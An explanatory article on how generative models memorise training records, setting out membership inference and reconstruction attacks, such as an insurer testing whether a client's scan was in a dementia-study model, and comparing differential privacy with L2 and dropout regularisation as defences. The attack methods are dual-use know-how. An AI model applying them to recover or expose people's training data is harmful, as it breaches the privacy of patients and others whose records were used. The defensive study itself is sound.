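# Differential privacy and regularisation as defences against memorisation in generative models, on small and large datasets

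## Memorisation, the attacks that reveal it, and the two kinds of defence

A generative model learns from existing examples to produce new ones of the same kind, such as pictures, sentences or rows of a table. Developers train these models on private as well as public data, and some hospitals hope to share artificial scans where privacy prevents them from sharing real ones. This fails if the model memorises details of individual scans, because someone with access to the model may be able to identify whose scans it was trained on, or even recover a scan. Developers have two broad ways to reduce that risk. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure that provably limits how much any single training example can change the result. Ordinary regularisation consists of techniques that engineers already use to keep a model from fitting its examples too closely. It is simpler and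 usually needs less computation, but it gives no privacy guarantee.

A record is one training example, which may be an image, a table row or a text sequence. Most of the research concerns four kinds of generative model. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into, say, an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic output. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress each record into a short random code and to rebuild the record from that code. Its second half, the decoder, then turns new random codes into new records. Training a diffusion model involves mixing clean images with random noise in varying proportions and adjusting the model to predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes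 a little at a time. A language model assigns probabilities to the next word or word fragment given the text so far, and writes by choosing one fragment after another. For example, after "The dog barked at the", it may give "cat" a higher probability than "moon" (Lemley and Cooper, 2026, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*).

### Memorisation, overfitting and copying

A model memorises a particular record when it retains information about that record beyond what the general pattern of the data gives. For example, a language model that completes "The dog barked at the" with "cat" has learned something about English, while one that completes a private letter word for word has retained information about the letter itself.

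The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman turned this idea into a quantity for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of reconstruction attacks, restate it. Train the model many times with record i in the data and many times without it. The memorisation of record i is the difference between two probabilities:

mem(i) = Pr(the model labels record i correctly, trained with i) − Pr(the model labels record i correctly, trained without i)

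If models classify a blurred photo correctly 95% of the time when it was in their training set and 30% of the time when it was not, the photo's memorisation score is the difference, 0.65. An ordinary photo that every model classifies correctly, whether or not it was in the training set, scores about zero. For a generator, researchers can make the same comparison using how well the model denoises an image or how probable it makes a text.

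Overfitting differs from memorisation, though people often confuse the two. A model overfits when it does better on its training records than on new records from the same source, and engineers measure this as an average over the whole set. A clear average gap implies that at least some records left a trace, but a small gap implies very little about any one record, since ten thoroughly memorised records in a set of 10,000 barely change the average. Language models memorise passages even after developers have removed duplicates from the training text on a massive scale, and *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) concludes from such findings that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for memorisation. The developers of Google's image generator Imagen reported that they did not find overfitting to be an issue, but Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023)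 then recovered training images from it in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. The distinction matters when comparing defences because regularisation targets overfitting.

Memorisation also differs from copying in the output. Lemley and Cooper treat memorisation as a property of the model itself, and extraction, getting the memorised material out, as its observable consequence. Whether a copy appears depends on the prompt, the rule for choosing among probable words, and any filter between the model and its users. A chatbot may therefore never print a passage that its model has memorised. Several of the definitions collected in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) count a text as memorised only if some prompt makes the model reproduce it. These definitions are practical, but they miss records that leave a detectable trace and are never reproduced in full.

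### Asking whether a record was in the data

A membership inference attack tests whether a given record was in the training set. Suppose a hospital trains a diffusion model on the brain scans of 1,000 patients in a dementia study and publishes the model so that others can generate artificial scans. An insurer has a scan of one of its clients. The scan looks unremarkable, but if it was in the training set, the client probably has diagnosed or suspected dementia.

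The insurer's analyst adds known random noise to the scan, runs the model to predict that noise, and measures the prediction error. Training reduced this error on the hospital's records, so an unusually small error is evidence that the scan was among them. The analyst classifies the scan as a training record if the error is below a chosen threshold. Most membership attacks on diffusion models work this way, according to *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025), and they usually assume that the attacker can access the model's intermediate denoising steps as well as its finished images.

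Using one threshold for all scans is crude, since a plain, typical scan may give a small error in any model. A better attacker trains reference models (also called shadow models) on similar data, some with the scan and some without, and checks which group the hospital's model resembles. This requires access to the model, a copy of the data point in question, and computers to run comparison models, according to Georg Kaissis, a specialist in medical AI, in the Technical University of Munich press release *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026).

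The attacker must therefore already have the scan, and learns only whether it was in the training data. That can do harm when the cohort is specific. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) gives the example of a clinical record whose presence in a disease model's training data reveals that the patient has the disease. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) makes the same point about cancer cohorts.

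Generators of this size retain patients' scans. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained diffusion models on four medical datasets of between 242 and 10,000 images. They found that, on average, the models had memorised 37.2% of the training images, and that 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies of patient data. They counted a synthetic image as a copy if it was closer to a training image than 95% of the nearest unseen real images were. These percentages measure copying rather than the success rate of the insurer's attack, but a model that produces copies is unlikely to resist that attack.

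### Getting the record back

A reconstruction attack recovers the content of a training record. Nasr and colleagues carried one out on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator with 890 million parameters, trained on 160 million captioned images. They picked the 350,000 most-duplicated training images, because models are far more likely to memorise duplicates, and generated 500 images from each caption. Runs from different random starting points normally give different pictures, so when at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers predicted that the model was repeating a training image, and then checked. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" produced an almost exact copy of the training photograph of that American author. They recovered over a hundred such near-copies from Stable Diffusion and Imagen together. That is a tiny share of the images they tried, but they searched only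 for near-identical pictures and did not count those that were merely recognisable.

Membership inference needs much less information from the model than reconstruction does. Membership is a single bit, as Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) point out in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*. A greyscale scan of 256 by 256 pixels at eight bits each takes 524,288 bits to store. An attacker who knows what brains look like needs far fewer, but still a great many. Wen and colleagues describe membership inference as a decision problem, in which the attacker already has a candidate, and reconstruction as a search problem over all possible images. A model can leak enough information for membership inference but far too little for reconstruction, so a privacy budget too loose to prevent the first may still prevent the second.

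Whether it is worse to leak membership or a training example depends on the data. Balle and colleagues imagine a model trained on pictures that people shared privately in a social network. Everyone may know who belongs to the network, so membership reveals nothing, but a recovered picture is a serious breach. In the dementia study, revealing that someone was in the training data does the harm.

These terms are used inconsistently, which has misled readers. Extraction is reconstruction from the model's own output, as with the Lotz photograph. Reconstruction can also work without any output. Balle and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows every training record except one, and trained a second network to turn the released model's weights into an image of the missing record. Nasr and colleagues use "data reconstruction" only for completing an image that the attacker partly knows, which is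 narrower than the sense used here. A VAE's "reconstruction error" is the difference between a record and the decoder's version of it, and an attacker who thresholds that error is doing membership inference, not reconstruction.

Model inversion means recovering an input, or a typical input, from a model's outputs or internal activations. In the classic version, the attacker starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts it until a face-recognition model is highly confident that it shows person 17. The result may look like person 17 without matching any training photograph. Wen and colleagues count inversion among reconstruction attacks, whereas the US standards institute NIST (2025) holds that it cannot directly reconstruct training data. NIST's distinction is more useful for judging defences. If person 17 is recognisable because the model has learned its task, a defence that hides single records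 has not failed.

### Scoring an attack

A membership attacker scores each candidate record and chooses a threshold above which to label it a member, meaning that it was in the training set. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly labels as members. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC (area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.0.

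AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can be low even for an attacker who identifies some members with certainty. Suppose two attackers each face 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The first recognises ten members with certainty and gives everyone else a random lower score. Her AUC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The second recognises no members, but rules out 300 non-members as too odd to have been in the data and gives everyone else a random higher score. His AUC is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

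If each attacker is allowed one false positive, a rate of 0.1%, the first identifies about eleven members, ten of them with certainty. The second identifies one or two, by luck. The second attacker has a much higher AUC, but only the first reliably identifies any members.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures with several standard measures against overfitting, including weight decay. They then attacked it by labelling the pictures with the lowest training error as members of the training set. The attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced set, but it was better at identifying non-members, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% it found no members. Their own attack, which uses reference models, did about ten times better than earlier attacks at such low rates. A regularised model that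 appears safe against a weak attack may therefore still be vulnerable to a stronger one.

Researchers have largely accepted this lesson. *LeakBoost* (2026), a recent paper on membership attacks, treats the true positive rate at a low false positive rate as a main measure and AUC as a supplement. *Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on diagnostic models succeeded almost perfectly for some individual patients, while the aggregate result hardly differed from guessing.

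Low false positive rates matter in practice because members are usually rare. If 1,000 people in a city of a million took part in a study, an attack with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly identify about 9,990 residents as participants. Low rates are hard to measure on small datasets. With 300 non-members to test on, a single mistake is already a rate of 0.33%, so a researcher has to train many models and pool the results to get a meaningful figure at 0.1%.

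### Regularisation: the L2 penalty and dropout

Training normally means searching for weights θ (the model's adjustable numbers) that make the average loss, or error, on the n training records as small as possible. The L2 penalty adds a cost for large weights:

J(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ loss(θ, xᵢ) + λ‖θ‖²

Here xᵢ is the i-th record, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each step of plain gradient descent moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces J. With step size η, the penalty multiplies every weight by 1 − 2ηλ before the usual step, which is why it is also called weight decay.

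A penalty on large weights can be expected to give some privacy, because fitting one unusual record closely often takes large, finely balanced weights, which the penalty discourages. Each record contributes only 1/n of the average loss, so at a fixed λ its influence relative to the penalty shrinks as the dataset grows. But the penalty sets no hard limit, so the model can still fit a record closely if that record's loss is large enough.

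Dropout works on the network's units, the small computing elements in each layer. At every training step:

1. For each unit in the chosen layers, draw at random whether to switch it off. With a drop rate of 0.5, each unit has an even chance.
2. Scale up the outputs of the remaining units (doubling them at a drop rate of 0.5) so that the total signal stays about the same.
3. Compute the loss and its gradient on this thinned network and update the weights.
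4. Restore all the units and draw again for the next batch.

Dropout switches off random units during training, but the finished model normally runs with every unit on. Because a unit cannot rely on particular other units being present during training, it is harder for a finely tuned combination of units to memorise one record. However, dropout does not limit how much a single record can change the weights at any step. Whether it reduces leakage has to be tested, and a result for one dataset or attack may not hold for another.

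### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Differential privacy starts from the single record. Call two datasets neighbours if one is the other with a single record added or removed. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result an observer may look for by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Since D and D′ can swap places, the limit holds in both directions. The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, at ε = 1 about 2.7, and at ε = 8 nearly 3,000. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a practical guide by researchers mostly at Google, call values below ten reasonable and values under one strong. A factor of 3,000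 seems to offer almost no protection, and much of the interest in private training at such budgets comes from how far real attacks fall short of the formal limit.

The allowance δ has to shrink as the dataset grows. A procedure that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition even at ε = 0, and with δ = 1/n it would expose one record on average. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend a δ smaller than 1/n, such as 1/n^1.1, which is about 0.00004 for 10,000 records.

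The choice of what counts as one record determines whom the guarantee protects. If a patient contributed five scans and each scan counts as one record, the guarantee for the patient as a whole is weaker than the published ε. Anything computed from a differentially private model without going back to the data has the same guarantee as the model, so a hospital can generate as many artificial scans as it likes with no further loss of privacy.

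The standard way to train a neural network under this definition is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent. It repeats the following steps:

1. Sample a batch at random, so that each of the n records enters with probability B/n, where B is the intended batch size.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ for each record in the batch separately. The gradient is the direction and size of the change in weights that this record calls for.
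3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). With C = 1, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by B and take a step of size η with the result.
7. Add the step's privacy cost to the running account, and stop when the budget runs out.

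Clipping and noise only work together. Clipping ensures that no record can shift the gradient sum by more than C, and noise on the scale of C then blurs any shift of that size. Clipping uses the same measure of length as the L2 penalty, which causes some confusion, but it limits each record's gradient, not the size of the weights. DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients and leaves the records unchanged, although Kaissis, in TUM's press release, describes differential privacy as small modifications to the training data.

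The accounting in the last step matters because privacy loss accumulates. A hundred steps at ε = 0.1 each come to ε = 10 by simple addition. A sharper theorem, advanced composition, lowers the total to about 5.9 but adds 0.00001 to δ, and the software that practitioners now use gives lower totals still. Random sampling also reduces the loss, because any given record is probably left out of any given step. Dataset size matters partly for this reason, since at a fixed batch size, more records mean a smaller chance of selection and a smaller privacy loss per step. Larger batches spread the same noise over more records, but they take more computing, and a small dataset may not have enough records to fill them.

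### What has to be compared

Differential privacy and regularisation offer different kinds of protection, so a comparison between them has to specify the attack, the records at risk and the number of training records. A regularisation penalty that stops verbatim copying may still leave membership detectable. Differential privacy with a loose ε may stop reconstruction even though its formal limit on membership inference is nearly meaningless. The size of the dataset also affects memorisation under both defences.

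*Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) analyses a linear generator and measures how closely a generated sample matches its nearest training record, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the data have very many dimensions, the match is roughly √(2 ln n / (n(1 + σ²))), where n is the number of training records and σ² is the strength of the regularisation, not DP-SGD's noise. Without regularisation, the match is 0.30 for 100 records and 0.04 for 10,000. In this setting, a hundred times more data therefore reduces the match by a factor of about seven, while setting σ² to 1 reduces it by a factor of about 1.4. However, the formula describes the typical generated sample from a linear model, and patients with atypical records have the most to lose.

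## What the mathematics guarantees for each defence

Differential privacy limits how much including a given record can change the distribution of trained models. A membership attacker has to tell whether a model was trained with or without the record, so a limit on membership inference follows directly from the definition. Limits on reconstruction also depend on how hard the record is to guess in advance. An L2 penalty limits how far one record can move a model, but this is proved only for simple models, and the limit alone does not stop an attacker. Dropout by itself has been proved private only for one very restricted problem.

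### How far ε limits membership inference

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a patient's scan was in a hospital's training data. Some of the models that training could produce would lead her to answer "member", and the rest would lead her to answer "non-member". Let S be the set of models that make her answer "member", D the dataset with the scan, and D′ the same dataset without it. If the scan was in the data, she answers "member" with probability Pr(M(D) ∈ S), which is her true positive rate (TPR). If it was not, she answers "member" with probability Pr(M(D′) ∈ S), which is her false positive rate (FPR). Putting both into the definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy gives

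TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The definition also applies to the models outside S, and with D and D′ swapped. This gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ, which rearranges to

1 − TPR ≥ e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR)

The left-hand side is the share of members that the attacker misses. Both limits hold for every attack, including ones not yet invented, even if the attacker knows all the other records.

The table applies these limits at a false positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring δ. Balanced accuracy is the attacker's success rate when half the candidates are members. Its maximum is e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which occurs where the two limits meet.

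| ε | e^ε | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Best possible balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 0.88 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 0.9997 |

At ε = 8 the first limit has no effect, since 2,981 × 0.1% is 298%, which is above 100%. Under the second, the attacker must miss only about one member in 3,000. The mathematical guarantee at ε = 8 therefore rules out almost no membership attacks.

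The conclusion is much the same when members are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 study participants in a city of a million, a random resident has a 0.1% chance of being a participant. A model with ε = 1 can raise the attacker's estimate for that resident to at most 0.27%, but a model with ε = 8 can raise it to as much as 75%.

### Why a single ε overstates the risk

An (ε, δ) pair describes only part of a private training procedure's guarantee, because the same procedure satisfies a different ε for every δ. The full guarantee is a curve, f, which gives the smallest share of members an attacker can miss at each false positive rate. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, used this curve to calculate much lower risks than the usual conversions from ε give.

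In the simplest case, a hospital publishes one total with Gaussian noise added. An attacker who knows all the other records can subtract them, leaving a noisy number centred on zero if the target record is absent and on a larger value if it is present. If the release satisfies ε = 8 at δ = 10^-5, the two centres are at most 1.67 standard deviations of the noise apart. The exact curve then allows the attacker to identify at most 7.7% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with a balanced accuracy of at most 0.80, whereas the single (ε, δ) pair gives limits of 99.97% and 0.9997. Identifying 77 patients in 1,000 is still a serious leak. DP-SGD has its own curve, which accounting software can compute.

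Kulynych and colleagues proved that the same curve limits three other attacks. These are re-identification (singling out one person's record), attribute inference (working out an unknown detail, such as a diagnosis) and reconstruction. If the attacker would succeed with probability b without seeing the model, then with the model

success ≤ 1 − f(b)

An attacker who succeeded much more often with the model than without it could use her success as a membership test, and the curve limits all such tests. If she could guess a record correctly one time in 10,000 without the model, the plain (8, 10^-5) limit for the Gaussian release above would allow her to succeed up to 30% of the time with it, while the exact curve would allow at most 2%.

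They applied the method to the 2020 US Census, whose state-level data satisfy ε = 10.6 at δ = 10^-10. A standard analysis put the maximum increase in an attacker's success rate at more than 99 percentage points, an earlier and more careful method put it at 73, and theirs put it at 52. A tighter calculation also lets developers add less noise for the same risk, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70% in one text-classification test. In *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data* (2026), an article from the European health-data project SYNTHIA, two of the researchers describe a setting where the usual conversion indicates a 99% risk and theirs at most 26%.

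These bounds assume an attacker who knows every record except the target and has a probability distribution over what the target might be. Real attackers usually know less, so the assumption is cautious. The choice of b is a weaker point, because an organisation that assumes an unrealistically low b will report a low risk. Kulynych and colleagues warn against this. The bounds also apply to only one record, which in a language model's training text may be a single document rather than everything written about a person.

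### Reconstruction needs a much larger budget

Researchers often state reconstruction limits in terms of zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which replaces ε and δ with one number, ρ. A procedure M satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every α > 1,

D_α(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) ≤ ρα

Here D_α is the Rényi divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are:

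D_α(P ‖ Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α]

E_Q is the average over outcomes drawn from Q. A larger α gives more weight to outcomes that are much more likely under P than under Q. For a release with Gaussian noise, ρ is half the squared distance between the centres of P and Q, measured in standard deviations of the noise. When ρ = 1, the centres are 1.41 standard deviations apart. The ρ values of successive releases add up.

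A standard conversion rule, which Dong, Chen and Ozgur (2025), in *Leveraging Randomness in Model and Data Partitioning for Privacy Amplification*, restate, turns ρ into ε. For any α > 1, a ρ-zCDP procedure satisfies ε = ρα + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). Choosing the best α gives

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

With ρ = 1 and δ = 10^-5, ln(1/δ) is 11.5 and ε is 1 + 2√11.5, or about 7.8. Training at ε = 8 therefore corresponds to a ρ of about 1.

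Membership inference becomes possible at about this point. It fails when ρ is far below 1 and succeeds when ρ is far above 1. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, proved that accurate reconstruction needs a far larger budget. For a record made up of d numbers, such as pixel values, any attack on any ρ-zCDP procedure satisfies

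error ≥ (1/(2πe)) · exp(2(h − ρ)/d)

The error is the average squared difference between the attacker's version and the true record, divided by the record's average squared size. A blank record scores 1 and a perfect copy scores 0. The quantity h is the record's differential entropy after rescaling, which measures how unpredictable the record is to the attacker. If ρ is far below h, accurate reconstruction is impossible.

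The proof compares the information an attacker needs with the information the model reveals. A ρ-zCDP model reveals at most ρ nats (about 1.44ρ bits) about the record on average. Accurately reconstructing an unpredictable record takes far more.

If the d numbers are independent and Gaussian, the formula simplifies to error ≥ e^(−2ρ/d). The table uses d = 12,288, the number of values in a 64 by 64 pixel colour image. The membership column assumes a single release with Gaussian noise.

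| ρ | ε at δ = 10^-5 | Best balanced accuracy of membership inference | Lowest possible reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 7.8 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 31 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,215 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 12,288 | 13,040 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

At ρ = 10, an attacker may be able to tell with almost perfect accuracy whether the image was in the training data, but can reconstruct essentially none of the image.

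Neighbouring pixels in real images resemble each other, so a few hundred numbers may describe most of a scan. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues found that the error limit depends on this smaller number, the effective dimension. If 100 numbers describe the record and the attacker knows which combinations of pixels they stand for, the error limit at ρ = 100 falls to 0.14. A hospital that calculated the limit from the raw pixel count would overestimate its protection.

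They also proved the converse, that an attack succeeds once ρ is far above d, but only for linear regression with noise added to the finished weights. In their experiments on photographs of elephants and pandas, reconstruction began to work at about the predicted budget.

The impossibility result assumes that the target is independent of the other records, which fails if the attacker already has another scan of the same patient. It also applies only to error measured over the whole record. A yes-or-no diagnosis contains at most one bit, so a model with ρ = 1 could reveal it while hiding almost everything else in the record. For small facts like this, the relevant bounds are those of Kulynych and colleagues.

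### When a membership test is enough to rebuild records

Reconstruction is easier if the attacker has a list of candidates. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, studied an attacker who chooses the data distribution by drawing up a list of candidates from which the training set is randomly sampled. She then runs a membership test on every candidate and keeps those that test positive.

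For n training records and a failure probability p, the list has n²/p candidates, and the test's false positive rate must be around p²/n² or lower. Levi and Dagan proved that, with probability about 1 − p, the attacker then outputs only true training records. If the test identifies a share q of members, the attacker recovers about qn records.

With 1,000 records and p = 0.01, there are 100 million candidates, and the false positive rate has to be about one in ten billion. A test with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 100,000 candidates, far more than the 1,000 real records. Differential privacy is effective at such low rates. With ε = 8 and δ = 10^-5, the true positive rate is at most 2,981 × 10^-10 + 10^-5, or about 0.001%, so the attacker would recover at most about 0.01 of a record on average.

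The result is also consistent with the entropy limit, because picking one candidate from 100 million takes only about 27 bits, far fewer than an unknown image contains.

Levi and Dagan also applied their method to convex learning problems, where the loss has no separate local minima. Any algorithm that learns accurately on all data distributions from roughly the smallest possible number of records, with or without an L2 penalty, is open to reconstruction on some distribution, where an attacker can recover a constant fraction of the training set. A differentially private algorithm avoids this by using more records to reach the same accuracy. The theorem describes a worst case and does not show that any particular hospital's model is vulnerable. It requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as n^8, where n is the number of records (roughly 10^24 dimensions for 1,000 records),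 and it lets the attacker tailor the data distribution to the algorithm.

### What more records do for DP-SGD

DP-SGD includes each record in a given step with probability B/n, where B is the batch size. If this probability is small and the noise is not much smaller than the clipping length, each step costs roughly c · (B/n)² in ρ, where c depends only on the noise multiplier. Training for E epochs, or passes through the data, takes En/B steps, so the total is

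ρ ≈ c · (B/n)² · (En/B) = c · E · B/n

If the batch size, number of epochs and noise stay fixed, ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/n. When ρ is small, ε is roughly 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)), so ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Suppose a run on 10,000 records with batches of 100 has a total ρ of 1, which gives ε = 7.8 at δ = 10^-5. With 1,000,000 records, each record's chance of entering a step falls from 1% to 0.01%, while the number of steps per epoch rises from 100 to 10,000. The total ρ falls to 0.01 and ε to 0.69. Because δ should also shrink as the dataset grows, a fairer comparison uses δ = 10^-7, which gives ε = 0.81. A hundred times more data therefore divides ε by about ten. The table above shows the effect on membership inference at ρ = 1 and ρ = 0.01.

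If the developer also keeps the number of steps fixed, and so makes fewer passes through the larger dataset, ρ shrinks as 1/n² and ε as 1/n. Both rules are leading-order estimates, and developers should calculate the ε they publish with privacy accounting software.

### What an L2 penalty guarantees

For simple models, there is also a theorem about the L2 penalty and dataset size. Write the penalty as (λ/2)‖θ‖², which for the same λ is half as strong as the λ‖θ‖² used earlier, and let L be the greatest length that one record's gradient can have. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that if the loss is convex, replacing one record moves the best-fitting weights by at most

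2L/(λn)

They stated the result for L = 1. The argument has four steps:

1. At the best-fitting weights, the gradient of the whole objective is zero.
2. Replace one record. The old record contributed at most L/n to the gradient and the new one contributes at most L/n, so the gradient at the old weights is now at most 2L/n long.
3. The penalty curves the objective upwards by at least λ in every direction. Moving the weights a distance r therefore changes the gradient by at least λr.
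4. The gradient has to return to zero, so the weights move by at most 2L/(λn).

With L = 1 and λ = 0.01, one record can move the weights by at most 0.2 when n = 1,000, and by at most 0.0002 when n = 1,000,000. In practice this limit usually falls more slowly as n grows, because developers tend to weaken the penalty as data accumulate. If λ shrinks as 1/√n, a thousand times more data reduces the limit only about 32-fold.

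However small this movement is, the training is not differentially private, because it involves no randomness and each dataset leads to exactly one set of weights. An attacker who knows the other records can fit the model with and without the target record and see which result matches the trained model. Those weights have probability 1 under one dataset and 0 under the other, so no finite ε bounds the ratio. Chaudhuri and colleagues also point out that the penalised solution alone is not private for any ε.

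The attacker can even recover the record. The gradients of the records and the penalty sum to zero at the solution, so she can subtract the contributions of the penalty and the records she knows, leaving the target's gradient. In linear regression, that gradient is a multiple of the record itself. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues built their attack on this fact. Without noise, the gradient reveals the record's direction exactly at any penalty strength, unless the model fits the record perfectly. A larger dataset reduces the record's effect on the solution but does not remove it.

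An attacker who does not know the other records has a harder task, because her uncertainty about them hides the small change that one record makes to the model. This is how a regularisation penalty and a large dataset protect people in practice, so the protection depends on the attacker not knowing the other records.

The penalty helps provide formal privacy once developers add noise. If one record can move the weights only slightly, a little noise is enough to hide its influence. Chaudhuri and colleagues add a random vector whose average length is 2d/(nλε) for a model with d weights trained on n records. With d = 100, λ = 0.01 and ε = 1, that length is 20 for 1,000 records, which would overwhelm most models, and 0.02 for 1,000,000 records, which would hardly affect them.

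None of this applies to deep networks, which include all the generators considered here. Their loss is not convex, and in some directions it curves downwards, usually by more than a typical penalty can offset, so step 3 fails. Training also stops before it reaches an exact minimum, and changing one record can lead to a different solution. L has no fixed limit unless the developer clips the gradients. For a GAN or a diffusion model trained with weight decay, 2L/(λn) is therefore not a valid bound. DP-SGD's guarantee still holds because the algorithm limits each record's effect at every step, whatever the shape of the loss.

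### What dropout guarantees

Dropout seems a better candidate for formal privacy because it is random. Jain, Kulkarni and colleagues (2015) proved in *To Drop or Not to Drop* that dropout at a rate of 0.5 can give differential privacy without any other noise during training, but only for a very simple problem. Each record is a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per feature, and the algorithm must pick the feature that occurs least often. Dropout deletes each entry with probability one half before the algorithm counts how often each feature occurs.

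A feature that occurs in 10,000 records then has a count of about 5,000, give or take 50. Adding one record changes the count by at most one, and the random variation hides that. A feature that occurs in four records has a count of about two, give or take one, so a single record is much harder to hide. Jain and colleagues therefore have the algorithm first make a noisy estimate of how often the rarest feature occurs, and give no output if the estimate is too low. With their ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^-5, the rarest feature needs to occur in about 46 records, which is 4.6% of a set of 1,000 but only 0.005% of a set of a million.

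For the wider class of generalised linear models, which includes logistic regression, they proved only that replacing one record moves the weights by an amount of order 1/n. As with L2, they had to add Gaussian noise to get differential privacy. The noise is needed because dropout multiplies inputs by zero or one, which leaves a zero input at zero. Suppose only one patient's record contains a particular rare word. Training usually changes the weight for that word if the record is present, and never changes it otherwise. A weight that has moved from its starting value therefore proves that the record was in the training data.

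Dropout can still strengthen DP-SGD's guarantee. Dong and colleagues showed that at a drop rate of 0.5, each record effectively trains one of two halves of the affected layers, chosen at random. An attacker who does not know which half a record trained has a harder task, so the same noise gives a smaller ε. Clipping and noise are still necessary, and the choice of halves must stay secret.

### Why penalties on average fit can leave rare records exposed

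No theorem guarantees that regularisation protects every record used to train a deep network, and theory gives a reason to expect that it will leave some records memorised. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that accurate models often have to memorise rare examples.

Feldman's "Does Learning Require Memorization?" treats the data as a mixture of many small groups, for example bird photographs grouped by species, viewpoint and background. Much real data has a long tail, with a few common groups and a great many rare ones. A training set will then contain many singletons, each the only example of its group. If a singleton's group makes up about 1/n of the population, learning its label helps the model with future members of the group. If the singleton is an outlier that will never recur, learning its label is useless. The algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases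 from one example, so its best strategy is to memorise both.

Feldman calculated how much a model's error increases when it fails to fit singletons, the training records that are the only ones from their group. In one example, there are 50,000 groups, the frequency of the i-th most common is proportional to 1/i, and the training set has 50,000 records. About 17% of the records are singletons. Each singleton that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to the model's error on new data, where n is the number of training records, so an algorithm that fits none of them has an error about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible.

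When developers tune a penalty's strength for accuracy on new data, they therefore tend to choose one that is too weak to prevent memorisation. Feldman cites experiments consistent with this by Devansh Arpit and colleagues, who trained image classifiers with a range of regularisers. Nearly all the models still fitted almost every training label, although their accuracy on new images was at most 78%.

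The gap between training and test accuracy, the usual measure of overfitting, can be small even when a model has fully memorised some records. Feldman showed that the expected gap equals the average memorisation score over all records, so a developer who reduces it from 0.1 to 0.02 may have protected most patients and still left the rarest 2% fully memorised.

More data help if the new records belong to existing groups. With the same 50,000 groups and 5,000,000 records, the expected number of singletons is about seven. But larger datasets usually include new kinds of people, places and documents. If the number of groups also grows to 5,000,000, about 14% of the records are still singletons. Whether regularisation becomes safer with scale therefore depends on how many new groups the extra records add.

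Feldman's theorems concern labels in classification, so they apply to generators only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because a generator must also do well on rare kinds of record, and it can memorise much more than a label. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument with evidence that memorised rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of features.

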